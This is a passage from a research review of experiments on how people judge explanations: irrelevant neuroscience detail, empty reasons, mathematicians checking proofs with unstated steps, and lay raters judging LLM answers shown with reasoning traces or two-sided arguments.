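Väth and colleagues preregistered their online study and analysed 1,624 ratings from 430 people. They had hoped for 1,000 participants, so they may have missed a modest narrowing of the gap between ratings of good and circular explanations. They had also run a classroom version since 2008, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of averages for this item, but in both, the gap narrowed because adding neuroscience lowered ratings of the good explanation by about half a point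 and barely changed ratings of the circular one. The results varied so much from year to year that a stable pattern emerged only after about 400 students.

Irrelevant detail can mislead raters even if it raises all ratings equally. In the first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, the neuroscience sentence raised ratings slightly more than a real reason did, so a circular explanation with neuroscience would be rated about as highly as a good one without it. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested such pairings directly in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015). According to the summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared two explanations generally picked the good one, except when the bad one contained neuroscience and the good one did not.

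The basic effect of neuroscience on laypeople's ratings of explanations is fairly well established. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect.

The evidence for a related claim about brain images is much weaker. An early study suggested that a picture of a brain scan makes an article's reasoning seem better, but later researchers could not reproduce this, including one team that ran ten experiments with almost 2,000 people. Farah and Hook (2013) concluded in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* that the claim had little empirical support. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that adding a picture to the neuroscience sentence raised ratings by only 0.05 points.

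### Which details make an explanation seem better

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested whether the extra sentence raises ratings only because it makes the explanation longer or because it sounds scientific. In their second experiment, a sentence of irrelevant social science raised ratings by 0.18 points over no extra sentence, which was not statistically significant, while a neuroscience sentence raised them by 0.48. In the third and fourth experiments, explanations with neuroscience were rated about a third of a point higher than those with sentences from genetics, physics, computer science and other "hard" sciences. Explanations with hard-science sentences were not rated consistently higher than those with social-science ones, even though the students admired the natural sciences much more.

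Their preferred interpretation is that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, so a sentence about the brain seems relevant to an explanation of behavior even when it explains nothing. A sentence about gene expression is just as technical but seems less relevant.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed more generally that people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. They wrote explanations for 24 phenomena from six fields and added irrelevant information from the next more basic field, such as chemistry for biology. The four versions of each explanation differed by no more than four words, so length could not account for the result. The added information raised average ratings in five of the six fields, though the effect was statistically clear only for psychology. In social science, where the added information came from psychology, average ratings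 fell.

The narrowing is clearest among their 147 crowd workers. The added information raised the workers' average rating of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80, so the gap shrank by about a third.

The sample item that Hopkins and colleagues printed leaves some doubt about how irrelevant the additions were. The question was why male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, bob faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that males see other males as a threat and bob as a sign of aggression. The bad one mentioned only mating season and typical lizard behavior. The experimenters added to both explanations a sentence linking aggressive behavior to testosterone.

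This sentence adds nothing to the good explanation, which already mentions aggression. In the bad one, it is the only mention of aggression, and a reader could use it to guess that the males are aggressive toward each other. Some of those who rated the bad explanation higher may therefore have supplied the missing inference themselves rather than being swayed by the chemistry. Experts had confirmed that the additions explained nothing new, and one item can't show how often this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to treat every higher rating as a failure to notice the gap.

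### How much expertise helped

Adding neuroscience to explanations did not sway the experts in the 2008 study. Väth and colleagues similarly found that it raised ratings mainly among people with less education in the subject. Their most expert raters even rated circular explanations lower with neuroscience than without it.

But expertise did not clearly widen the gap between ratings of good and circular explanations in Väth and colleagues' study. Some people with years of experience in academia gave restatements a 2 or a 3. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts overestimate their knowledge, as Fisher and Keil found people do with the subjects they majored in at college. An expert who already knows the cause might also read a restatement as shorthand for it and rate the explanation they have in mind instead of the written one.

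Other evidence suggests that expertise helps raters tell good explanations from bad ones. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six scientific fields and philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that these experts' ratings averaged 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones. The gap was about 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 in the earlier study of crowd workers and undergraduates. The comparison is loose because the two groups took part in separate experiments.

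General reasoning ability helped in a more limited way. In three of their four experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that students who did better on at least one test of analytical thinking were also somewhat better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But irrelevant neuroscience swayed them about as much as it swayed everyone else. People who can spot a circular explanation apparently still give credit for irrelevant detail.

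None of these studies gives a hit rate, because the researchers asked people to rate the explanations, not to say whether each one was flawed. Hit rates can be roughly estimated from the averages and spreads by counting any rating below zero as a flag and assuming the ratings followed a bell curve. By that estimate, the crowd workers and undergraduates flagged about 39% of the bad explanations and 11% of the good ones, while the graduate-trained raters flagged about 63% and 16%. These figures could easily be off by ten percentage points, because a bell curve fits poorly on a scale that stops at 3. Still, even the trained raters probably gave a large minority of the bad explanations a rating of zero or higher.

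### Empty reasons at a copying machine and in an app

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether an empty reason would get people to do a favour. An experimenter approached 120 adults at a university library's copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", and others heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The reported proportions correspond to these numbers of people who agreed:

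| | No reason | "I have to make copies" | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

The empty reason worked almost as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, and pay attention to the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

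The groups were small, and the whole effect of the empty reason comes from five more people agreeing. For large favours, the advantage of a real reason was not statistically significant by the usual standard. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a critical blog post, counted 1,514 citations of the study and found recent ones that mention it without scepticism. The post also found a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, by Folkes (1985). In her first study, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenters gave, which suggests that people took in at least some of what they heard.

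A bigger problem for the present question is that the copying machine experiment measured only whether people let someone go first. Nobody rated an explanation, yet Hopkins and colleagues and *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* both cite the experiment as evidence that people prefer longer explanations. A person may notice that "I have to make copies" is no reason to go first and step aside anyway, because refusing over five pages would be petty.

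Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea with software. They gave 30 people with a background in information technology a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan weight-loss meals for their mother. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values, and they also saw how certain it was of each recommendation.

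Nine of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten of those who saw real explanations and two of those who saw none. Eight people in the empty group felt they understood how the app processed the data, but only six in the group with real explanations did. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each of the groups with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

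With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described the numbers but did not test them statistically. The study also measured trust, not whether people noticed that the explanations were empty. Three people in the empty group apparently did notice, since they said the information was not enough to justify overriding the mother's tastes. As in the copier experiment, the stakes were low, and Eiband and colleagues suggested repeating the study with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones.

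Empty explanations don't always help a system's reputation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people using an image classifier underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Perhaps people lose trust when an explanation looks wrong, but not when it is a fluent sentence with no content.

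### What this predicts for model explanations

Suppose a model's answer reads, "127 is prime because it has no other divisors. Fast primality tests work with powers of numbers modulo 127." The second sentence is true and technical, but it doesn't support the answer. Going by the experiments, raters should on average prefer an argument that none of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 divides 127 to a bare restatement like the first sentence, but adding the technical sentence should narrow the gap. Raters are most likely to be misled when they compare two answers and only the worse one has the technical detail. A long explanation can contain many such sentences, and can also put a lot of text between the conclusion and its restatement.

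This remains a prediction, because none of these experiments used text written by a language model. The experimenters usually added only a sentence or two of irrelevant detail to a short paragraph. Several paragraphs of irrelevant detail might impress readers more, or might make them suspicious. In the studies by Fernandez-Duque and by Hopkins and their colleagues, raters knew that the findings were true and that only the explanations varied in quality. Someone reading a model's answer often has to judge both whether the claim is true and whether the explanation is good.

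The prediction is also weaker for some subjects than for others. Irrelevant detail raised ratings most clearly when it described the brain and the subject was behavior. Mathematics has no obvious lower level of explanation, as the brain is for behavior, so the sentence about powers modulo 127 may not raise ratings.

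## Experiments on mathematical proofs with unstated steps

Mathematicians conventionally leave out many of the reasons why one step of a proof follows from another, so anyone who checks a proof has to decide which omissions are acceptable. Researchers can also compare readers whose level of training they know, and ask them whether a proof is valid instead of how satisfied they are with it. Checking proofs is therefore the closest well-studied task to checking a model's explanation for missing inferences.

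Three of the main experiments used the same short student argument, which is meant to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. The student starts from n² = 3x for some whole number x, rewrites this as n × n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The omitted inference uses the standard theorem that if a prime number divides the product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. Here both numbers are n and 3 is prime, so 3 divides n.

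The gap can be filled, but the student never mentions primes, and the same wording could be used with 4. If n² = 4x, then n × n = 4x, "thus" 4 divides n. This is false for n = 2, because 4 divides 2² but not 2. To tell the two versions apart, a reader must supply the missing theorem and notice that 4 isn't prime.

### Undergraduates on their own and with prompting

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, call this argument "The Gap". They showed it, along with three other student attempts at the same theorem, to eight undergraduates in a course that introduces mathematics majors to proofs. One of the other attempts was a sound but awkwardly written proof, another was full of algebraic errors, and the third assumed that n is a multiple of 3 and deduced that n² is too, which is the converse of the theorem. The students thought aloud as they judged each argument,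 then went through all four again.

At first, 15 of their 32 judgments were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". Selden and Selden conclude that the students would probably have done about as well by chance on a test. This conclusion is a little harsh because it counts "unsure" as a failure. Of the 23 definite judgments, 65% were correct, compared with 47% of all 32, but neither percentage is precise because there were only eight students and four arguments.

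The students were more suspicious of the omission than of the argument for the converse. Only one initially accepted "The Gap", while four rejected it and three were unsure. Four accepted the converse argument and only two rejected it. One student said that she "liked" the converse argument and could "see it better than the rest". Selden and Selden found that the students relied heavily on whether an argument gave them a feeling of understanding, which was also an unreliable signal in the self-rating experiments. When asked how they read proofs, the students said they went step by step and looked for anything left out.

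By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 judgments were correct. All eight students accepted the sound proof, six rejected "The Gap" and seven rejected the converse argument. Their hit rate on the three flawed arguments rose from 42% to 75%.

Selden and Selden attribute the improvement to further reflection, much of it prompted by the interviewer, who also taught the course. One student read the converse argument aloud and said she thought it was a proof. After several questions and half a minute of silence, she changed her mind and explained that the argument showed the wrong number to be a multiple of 3.

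This suggests that the students already knew enough to find many of the flaws but did not use that knowledge until someone made them look again. However, no comparison group reread the arguments without an interviewer. Some of the interviewer's questions may also have given hints, such as when the interviewer asked this student where a particular letter in the argument had come from. A rater working alone would not be asked such questions, and an interviewer who did not know where the flaw was could not ask them as well.

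School teachers also have trouble judging proofs. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes interviews with 16 highly qualified high school teachers, many of whom were willing to accept flawed arguments. He also describes research on trainee elementary teachers, who would accept flawed arguments in a traditional two-column layout but reject valid proofs written as paragraphs. This suggests that a neat list of steps can make an argument look more rigorous than it is. However, the arguments had various flaws, so these results don't show how often teachers miss an omitted inference in particular.

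### Mathematicians who see the same gap and disagree

Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud as they evaluated the same four student arguments, then up to four harder ones. All eight rejected the argument with algebraic errors and the one for the converse. Seven accepted the sound proof, and the eighth rejected it because its first three lines were so awkward.

All eight also noticed that the theorem about primes would bridge the gap in "The Gap". Five nevertheless judged the proof invalid, two judged it valid, and one declined to give a verdict. They had difficulty mainly because they didn't know what the students had already learned. One mathematician reasoned that it would be "silly" to set this problem to students who had already seen the theorem, so he concluded that they hadn't seen it and that the author needed to justify the step. Another thought the argument was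 correct, but said students could not use a theorem that their course had not yet proved. The one who withheld judgment said he would accept the argument from the interviewer, but would need to know more before accepting it from a student.

If "The Gap" counts as flawed, only five in eight of these mathematicians correctly rejected it, though all of them found the omission. A rater's final verdict can therefore seriously understate how well they notice gaps.

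Who wrote an argument also affects how mathematicians check it. Six of the eight told Weber they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they were more inclined to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that he usually assumed something strange in a student's proof was nonsense, but would look deeper if a mathematician had written it. Readers of a chatbot's answer presumably differ in which attitude they take. Those who treat the chatbot as a colleague will work hard to fill the gaps in its answer, and may not think of them as faults.

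On the harder arguments, experts sometimes noticed a gap but could not resolve it. One of these arguments was a number theory proof from *The American Mathematical Monthly*, a journal with a broad readership. None of the eight mathematicians did research in number theory, although some worked in related fields. Four of them could not determine whether one of the proof's steps was justified. Three of these four gave no verdict, and the fourth said "probably valid". An "unsure" option is useful in such cases because a forced yes or no would hide that a rater had found a step they could not check.

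Weber also counted how the mathematicians dealt with individual statements. In the 225 cases where a participant read a statement that they could reasonably judge, they:

- accepted it at once, without comment, in 122 cases;
- rejected it in 20 cases;
- could not decide in 6 cases;
- were unsure at first but then found a reason to accept it in 77 cases.

The mathematicians worked out something close to a full proof of the step in only 15 of those 77 cases. They used informal arguments in 33 cases and examples in 19. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 for every even a after trying only a = 2, which gives 10. The claim is true, but one example is not enough to prove it. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may sometimes have wanted only enough confidence to continue reading.

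The 122 silent acceptances are harder to interpret. A mathematician may have supplied an obvious warrant too quickly to mention it, or may have passed over the step without looking for one. Thinking aloud records only what people say, so it can't distinguish the two.

### Verdicts on six proofs

Inglis and Alcock compared 18 first-year undergraduates with 12 research mathematicians at the same university. Participants judged the four arguments about multiples of 3, which they were told students had written, and two that they were told had been submitted to a mathematics journal. The last two columns show how many people accepted each argument:

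| Argument | Flaw or omission | Mathematicians (of 12) | Undergraduates (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1: multiples of 3, by odd and even cases | False algebra | 0 | 9 |
| Proof 2: multiples of 3, by contradiction | Sound but awkwardly written | 7 | 11 |
| Proof 3: multiples of 3, "The Gap" | Theorem about primes unstated | 5 | 4 |
| Proof 4: multiples of 3, the converse | Starts from what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
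| Proof 5: the integral of 1/x | Steps about limits unstated | 6 | 11 |
| Proof 6: infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | False rule stated | 0 | 8 |

The mathematicians rejected Proofs 1, 4 and 6 every time. The undergraduates rejected them 48% of the time and rejected Proof 2, which was sound, 39% of the time, so they barely distinguished good arguments from bad ones.

The mathematicians' perfect record mostly concerns wrong steps, not omitted ones. In Proof 6, for example, the author states that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. A reader can find this error by testing the stated claim, without working out an unstated rule.

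On "The Gap", 14 of the 18 undergraduates (78%) rejected the argument, compared with 7 of the 12 mathematicians (58%). This difference is not statistically significant, and its meaning depends on the scoring. The percentages are hit rates if the omission is unacceptable, which favors the undergraduates, but false-alarm rates if it is acceptable, which favors the mathematicians. Most participants did not explain their verdicts, so it is impossible to know whether the undergraduates noticed that the conclusion came without a reason or simply thought that the argument looked too short to be a proof.

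Proof 4 contains the same leap as "The Gap". It goes straight from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3 to n = 3m, which means that n is a multiple of 3. The theorem about primes would justify that step too, yet all 12 mathematicians rejected the argument. One difference is that "The Gap" includes the line n × n = 3x just before the leap, which reminds an informed reader of a rule about products. Proof 4 instead calculates n² again after the leap and ends with an unsupported claim about m. Mathematicians seem more willing to accept an omitted inference when the surrounding steps suggest that the writer had the right justification in mind, but this comparison is only suggestive because Proof 4 has so many other faults.

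### What Proof 5 leaves out

Proof 5, which split the mathematicians evenly, concerns the standard result that the integral of 1/x is ln(x), the natural logarithm, plus a constant. The usual formula for integrating a power of x gives xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant, but it fails when k = −1 because it would require dividing by zero. The author gets around this by choosing the constant so that the formula becomes

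y = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1)

and then letting k approach −1. For x = 2, this gives about 0.718 when k = −0.9 and 0.696 when k = −0.99, while ln(2) is about 0.693. The author shows that y approaches ln(x) and concludes that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant.

At least two steps need more justification than the author gives. To find the limit, the author appeals to "properties of e", meaning that (1 + y/n)ⁿ approaches eʸ as n grows. This is usually stated for a fixed y, but here y changes with n. The author also assumes that if the functions xᵏ approach 1/x, their integrals approach the integral of 1/x.

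That assumption fails for some functions. One example is a rectangle that starts at zero on the horizontal axis and has width 1/n and height n. Its area is 1 for every n. But as n grows, the rectangle narrows until any given point to the right of zero lies outside it, so the height at that point becomes 0 and stays 0. The limiting function therefore has area 0. This doesn't happen in Proof 5, because xᵏ approaches 1/x evenly across any range between two positive numbers. Both gaps can be filled, but doing so takes some university-level analysis.

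Some of the mathematicians, including the one who told Inglis and Alcock about assumptions "hidden under the hood", clearly noticed that something was missing. Another could not tell which definitions the author was using. She pointed out that mathematicians often *define* the logarithm as the integral of 1/x and then derive the properties of e from it, which would leave almost nothing to prove. She still said she would bet the argument worked.

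The people who called a proof valid rarely explained why, so nobody knows how many of the six who accepted Proof 5 noticed the same assumptions and filled them in, and how many missed them.

### What readers look at

Inglis and Alcock also tracked participants' eye movements. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes on formulae over the six proofs, so the difference came from the mathematicians spending longer on the words. Authors mostly use words to show how one line follows from another. In "The Gap", every equation is correct and the reader needs to question the word "thus".

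The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, and the undergraduates about 53 times. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, as one would expect if the mathematicians were looking for the warrant that connects them.

To test this interpretation, Inglis and Alcock examined Proof 6 more closely. They classified six of the eight transitions between its lines as needing a warrant and two as not needing one, for example because the next line only introduced a definition. They then counted how often participants looked at a line, went back to the previous one and returned. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for transitions that needed a warrant than for those that did not, and the undergraduates did it 5.0 more times.

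These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They appear to be total counts. If so, people would have higher counts for the six transitions than for the two even if they paid no attention to warrants. Someone who looked back three times at every transition would have counts of 18 and 6, a difference of 12, while someone who looked back twice would have 12 and 4, a difference of 8. The mathematicians looked back more in general, which alone could explain part of the difference between the groups. Inglis and Alcock also acknowledge that eye movements don't show why people look somewhere or whether they find what they are looking for.

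If the mathematicians were searching for warrants, they may have been better than the undergraduates at recognising where one was needed. Alternatively, both groups may have recognised the need, and the undergraduates may have put less effort into searching. The second explanation is more encouraging, because getting people to search harder would be easier than teaching them years of mathematics. It also fits the earlier study, in which students improved when an interviewer kept them looking.

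Experts' descriptions of how they check proofs are not a reliable substitute for watching them do it. In one survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. In the eye-tracking experiment, though, mathematicians typically didn't look at the last line until about halfway through their reading time. Critics replied that the proofs were too short to need skimming. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), ten mathematicians each read a research paper of their own choice as if reviewing it. The study defined skimming as reaching the last third of the paper in the first third of the reading time, and none of them did this. Perhaps mathematicians use "skim" to mean something slower, but a rater's claim to have checked every step should be treated with similar caution.

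### Missed gaps or different standards?

The mathematicians who disagreed about "The Gap" while thinking aloud had all noticed the omission, so they were applying different standards. Experts may disagree about other arguments because some of them missed something. To study the cause of disagreement on a larger scale, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus, and reported the results in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*.

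The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether the proof was valid. When those who had accepted it then saw a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, they usually did not change their minds. This suggests that most of them had not accepted the proof because they overlooked the problem. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

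People also tend to defend a verdict they have already given, which could produce the same result. To test this, researchers could show mathematicians an outright error they had overlooked and count how many changed their minds. If nearly all did, stubbornness would be a poor explanation for the calculus result.

Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. They may be used to papers that leave more of this kind of reasoning unstated, or they may have less recent practice with the relevant theory and so be more likely to miss a problem. Both explanations are plausible, so this finding doesn't help much to decide whether the two groups have different standards or one group missed more gaps.

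The mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. Someone who rejects an argument can usually point to a particular problem, but accepting it requires being satisfied that there are none. Some of those who accepted it may also have been less confident because they noticed an unstated step and gave the author the benefit of the doubt. In either case, it seems worth asking those who accept an argument hesitantly which step made them hesitate.

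Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement when they asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. According to the summary by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% accepted two typical textbook proofs and rejected an argument based only on examples. The mathematicians were divided on the other two, with 62% accepting a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepting a purely visual one.

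These results are compatible with the disagreement over the calculus argument, because mathematicians can agree on polished textbook proofs and still disagree on rougher ones. Typical textbook proofs use standard methods and leave out only what their readers are expected to supply, so mathematicians have little to disagree about. The roughness of Proof 2 in the eye-tracking experiment may likewise explain why 5 of 12 mathematicians rejected it, although its mathematics is sound. A student wrote it and left the reader to work out, for example, that n is the number represented by 3k + 1 or 3k + 2.

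Weber and Czocher also found that the mathematicians knew others might not share their verdicts on the visual and computer-assisted proofs. In a talk, Weber (2015) treated proof as a concept with several typical features, including being convincing, being deductive, following accepted rules of inference and letting a reader fill in every gap. People can easily agree on whether an argument is a proof if it has all of these features or almost none of them. They are more likely to disagree if it convinces them but leaves them to fill a gap they think the author should have filled.

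On balance, the evidence suggests that mathematicians disagree about short proofs with bridgeable gaps mainly because they apply different standards. It is much weaker evidence about how often they miss unbridgeable gaps. The theorems in "The Gap" and Proof 5 are both true, so a mathematician who accepted either argument without looking for the warrant would still have reached a true conclusion. None of these experiments included the version of "The Gap" with 4 in place of 3, where the same habit would lead to a false conclusion.

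Experimenters could distinguish missed gaps from differing standards by asking raters separately whether each argument omits a needed inference and, if so, whether the author may leave that inference to the intended reader. A single verdict of "valid" or "invalid" combines the two answers. The mathematicians' difficulty with "The Gap" also suggests that raters need to know who the intended reader is and what that reader already knows. Without this information, raters who detect every gap could still disagree about whether an argument is valid.

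### Training readers to explain each line

If inexperienced readers miss gaps partly because they don't look for warrants, teaching them to look should help. Inglis and Alcock based this suggestion on research into self-explanation, in which readers explain each part of a text to themselves using information beyond what is written. In earlier research they describe, school students who explained a biology text to themselves learned significantly more than students who read it twice. In another experiment, readers who had worked through brief training materials on self-explanation scored 30% higher on a comprehension test.

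Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) adapted the technique to proofs. Undergraduates worked alone through a short booklet that taught them to explain a proof to themselves as they read. In laboratory and classroom studies, the training improved their comprehension of proofs they read afterwards. It also made their reading behavior more like that of experts. This is promising for training raters, because a booklet is cheap and does not require a knowledgeable interviewer to sit with each reader.

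However, these trials measured comprehension, such as whether a student can say why a step in a valid proof follows. A rater also has to notice when a step doesn't follow, and practice at finding justifications might make that harder. One of the mathematicians in Weber's study justified the leap in "The Gap" by saying that if there is a 3 on one side of the equation, there must be a 3 on the other. He then added that because 3 is prime, it must be in one of the two factors. Without the remark about primes, a reader would be persuaded by the same explanation that the version with 4 is also correct.

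Training would therefore have to teach readers to look for warrants and then test the ones they come up with, for example by stating each one as a general rule and looking for a counterexample. Trained readers might not do this unless they are told that an argument might be wrong. An experiment could test this by mixing versions with 3 and 4 and comparing hit rates and false-alarm rates before and after training.

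Authors can also make checking easier by stating more warrants. A reader who sees "because 3 is prime" only has to judge whether that warrant is valid. In the version with 4, the author would have to write "because 4 is prime", which almost anyone could reject. Inglis and Alcock warn that spelling out too much may make readers less engaged and distract more advanced ones. They don't specify how much is too much, which probably depends as much on the reader as on the proof.

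## Experiments in which people check model answers with the reasoning shown

The readers in the proof experiments mostly had some mathematical training and knew they were judging an argument. People who check a chatbot's answer often know less about the subject than the answer requires, and mainly want to know whether it is right. Several recent experiments put people in roughly this position and showed them the model's reasoning beside its answer. The raters were mostly students or high school graduates, and nearly all the flaws were wrong answers or wrong steps. One experiment included missing steps among its nine kinds of planted error.

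### Exam problems that most raters could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers picked these problems because few participants would be able to solve them. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a flat $3 plus 25 cents for every right verdict.

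Each participant saw all eight answers in one of five forms, with 25 people assigned to each form:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, which another model wrote;
- the answer with an argument for it, by a model with instructions to explain why the answer was correct;
- the answer with arguments on both sides, where the same model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

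The wrong answers were R1's own mistakes, and the researchers did not classify them, so some explanations may have lacked a step and others may have contained a false one. Participants also judged only the answer, so they could reject a wrong one without finding a flaw in the reasoning.

One of the problems shows how a summary can lose inferences that were in the trace. It asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2. For any x, the fractions 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1, and x² cos x has the same value at x and −x. The contributions from x and −x therefore add up to x² cos x, and the whole integral equals the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2. The trace gives this derivation twice and then works through the remaining integration line by line. The summary states this simplification without a reason and arrives at the final value "after performing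 the necessary calculations". The answer is correct and readers could fill both gaps, but people who saw only the summary had to do that work themselves if they wanted to check it.

The table below gives the results. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, recall is the share of correct answers that participants accepted, and the hit rate here is the share of wrong answers that they rejected.

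| What participants saw | Precision | Recall | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 52.7% | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 58.1% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.4% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 56.1% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 59.1% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

The hit rates are calculated from the paper's figures for how often people accepted wrong answers. The paper also gives a second, slightly different set of figures. Because half the answers were wrong, the hit rate in that set is twice the accuracy minus the recall, or about 47% with the answer alone and 45% with the trace. Differences of a point or two between the rows are therefore not meaningful.

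People who saw only the answer rejected 46% of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Adding the reasoning trace led people to accept more of the correct answers but did not help them catch wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues describe traces as persuasive but not informative, because they "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". This is a fair description of the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. It doesn't fit the trace, because people accepted 54% of the wrong answers with or without it. If the trace had only been persuasive, people should have accepted more wrong answers when they saw it. I think the trace made people more willing to accept any answer but also gave them some information about whether it was right, and for wrong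 answers the two effects cancelled out.

### Arguments on both sides

According to Palod and colleagues, the two-sided explanation is the only one of the five forms that improves people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It had the highest hit rate, and people who saw it accepted more of the correct answers than people who saw the answer alone.

People who saw both sides were as accurate as people who saw the trace (the main text gives 60.4% for both). Those who saw both sides rejected 53% of the wrong answers and 32% of the correct ones, while those who saw the trace rejected 46% and 25%. The difference was 21 points in each group, so the two groups were equally good at telling the answers apart, but the trace group was more likely to accept an answer, whether it was correct or wrong.

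Statistical tests that adjusted for differences between participants and between problems gave similar results. Two-sided explanations led to more correct verdicts than the answer alone (p = 0.03) and to fewer accepted wrong answers than the one-sided argument (p = 0.02). They did not differ significantly from the trace in accuracy (p = 0.93) or in accepted wrong answers (p = 0.14). Even the advantage over the answer alone is uncertain, since a simpler comparison estimates it at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17. There is decent evidence that arguments on both sides are safer than an argument on one side, but not that they are better than the trace.

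The tie also depends on half the answers being wrong. If only 100 answers in 1,000 were wrong, and people accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw the trace would give the right verdict on 721 answers and those who saw both sides on 662. The two-sided group would catch 7 more wrong answers but reject 66 more correct ones, which could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does serious harm.

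It isn't clear why the objections helped. For the integral, they were that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, get the sign of one part wrong or forget a factor of ½, but R1 had made none of these mistakes. The model that wrote the objections had to produce some for every answer, so their presence wasn't evidence that the answer was wrong, and participants had to work out whether any of them applied. Perhaps the objections directed people to steps worth checking, much as the interviewer's questions did for the students in Selden and Selden's study. They didn't make people more suspicious overall, since participants accepted 57% of the answers both with the objections and with the answer alone.

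Some other attempts to make people more careful have worked less well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways to influence how much people rely on a model's advice. According to Palod and colleagues, these reduced over-reliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

### How familiarity with the problem changed the result

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. Their accuracy was:

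| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone, as expected if they compared it with their own. They did worse with the trace or with arguments on both sides, perhaps because the extra text led some of them to abandon a correct verdict. But some of these groups were probably tiny. For example, 8 correct verdicts out of 13 would give the figure of 61.5%.

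Palod and colleagues say that two-sided explanations help most when people are not confident that they can solve the problem. Among people who thought they might solve it with time, these explanations did help most, but only by about two points over the trace. Among those who could not solve it at all, the trace did slightly better.

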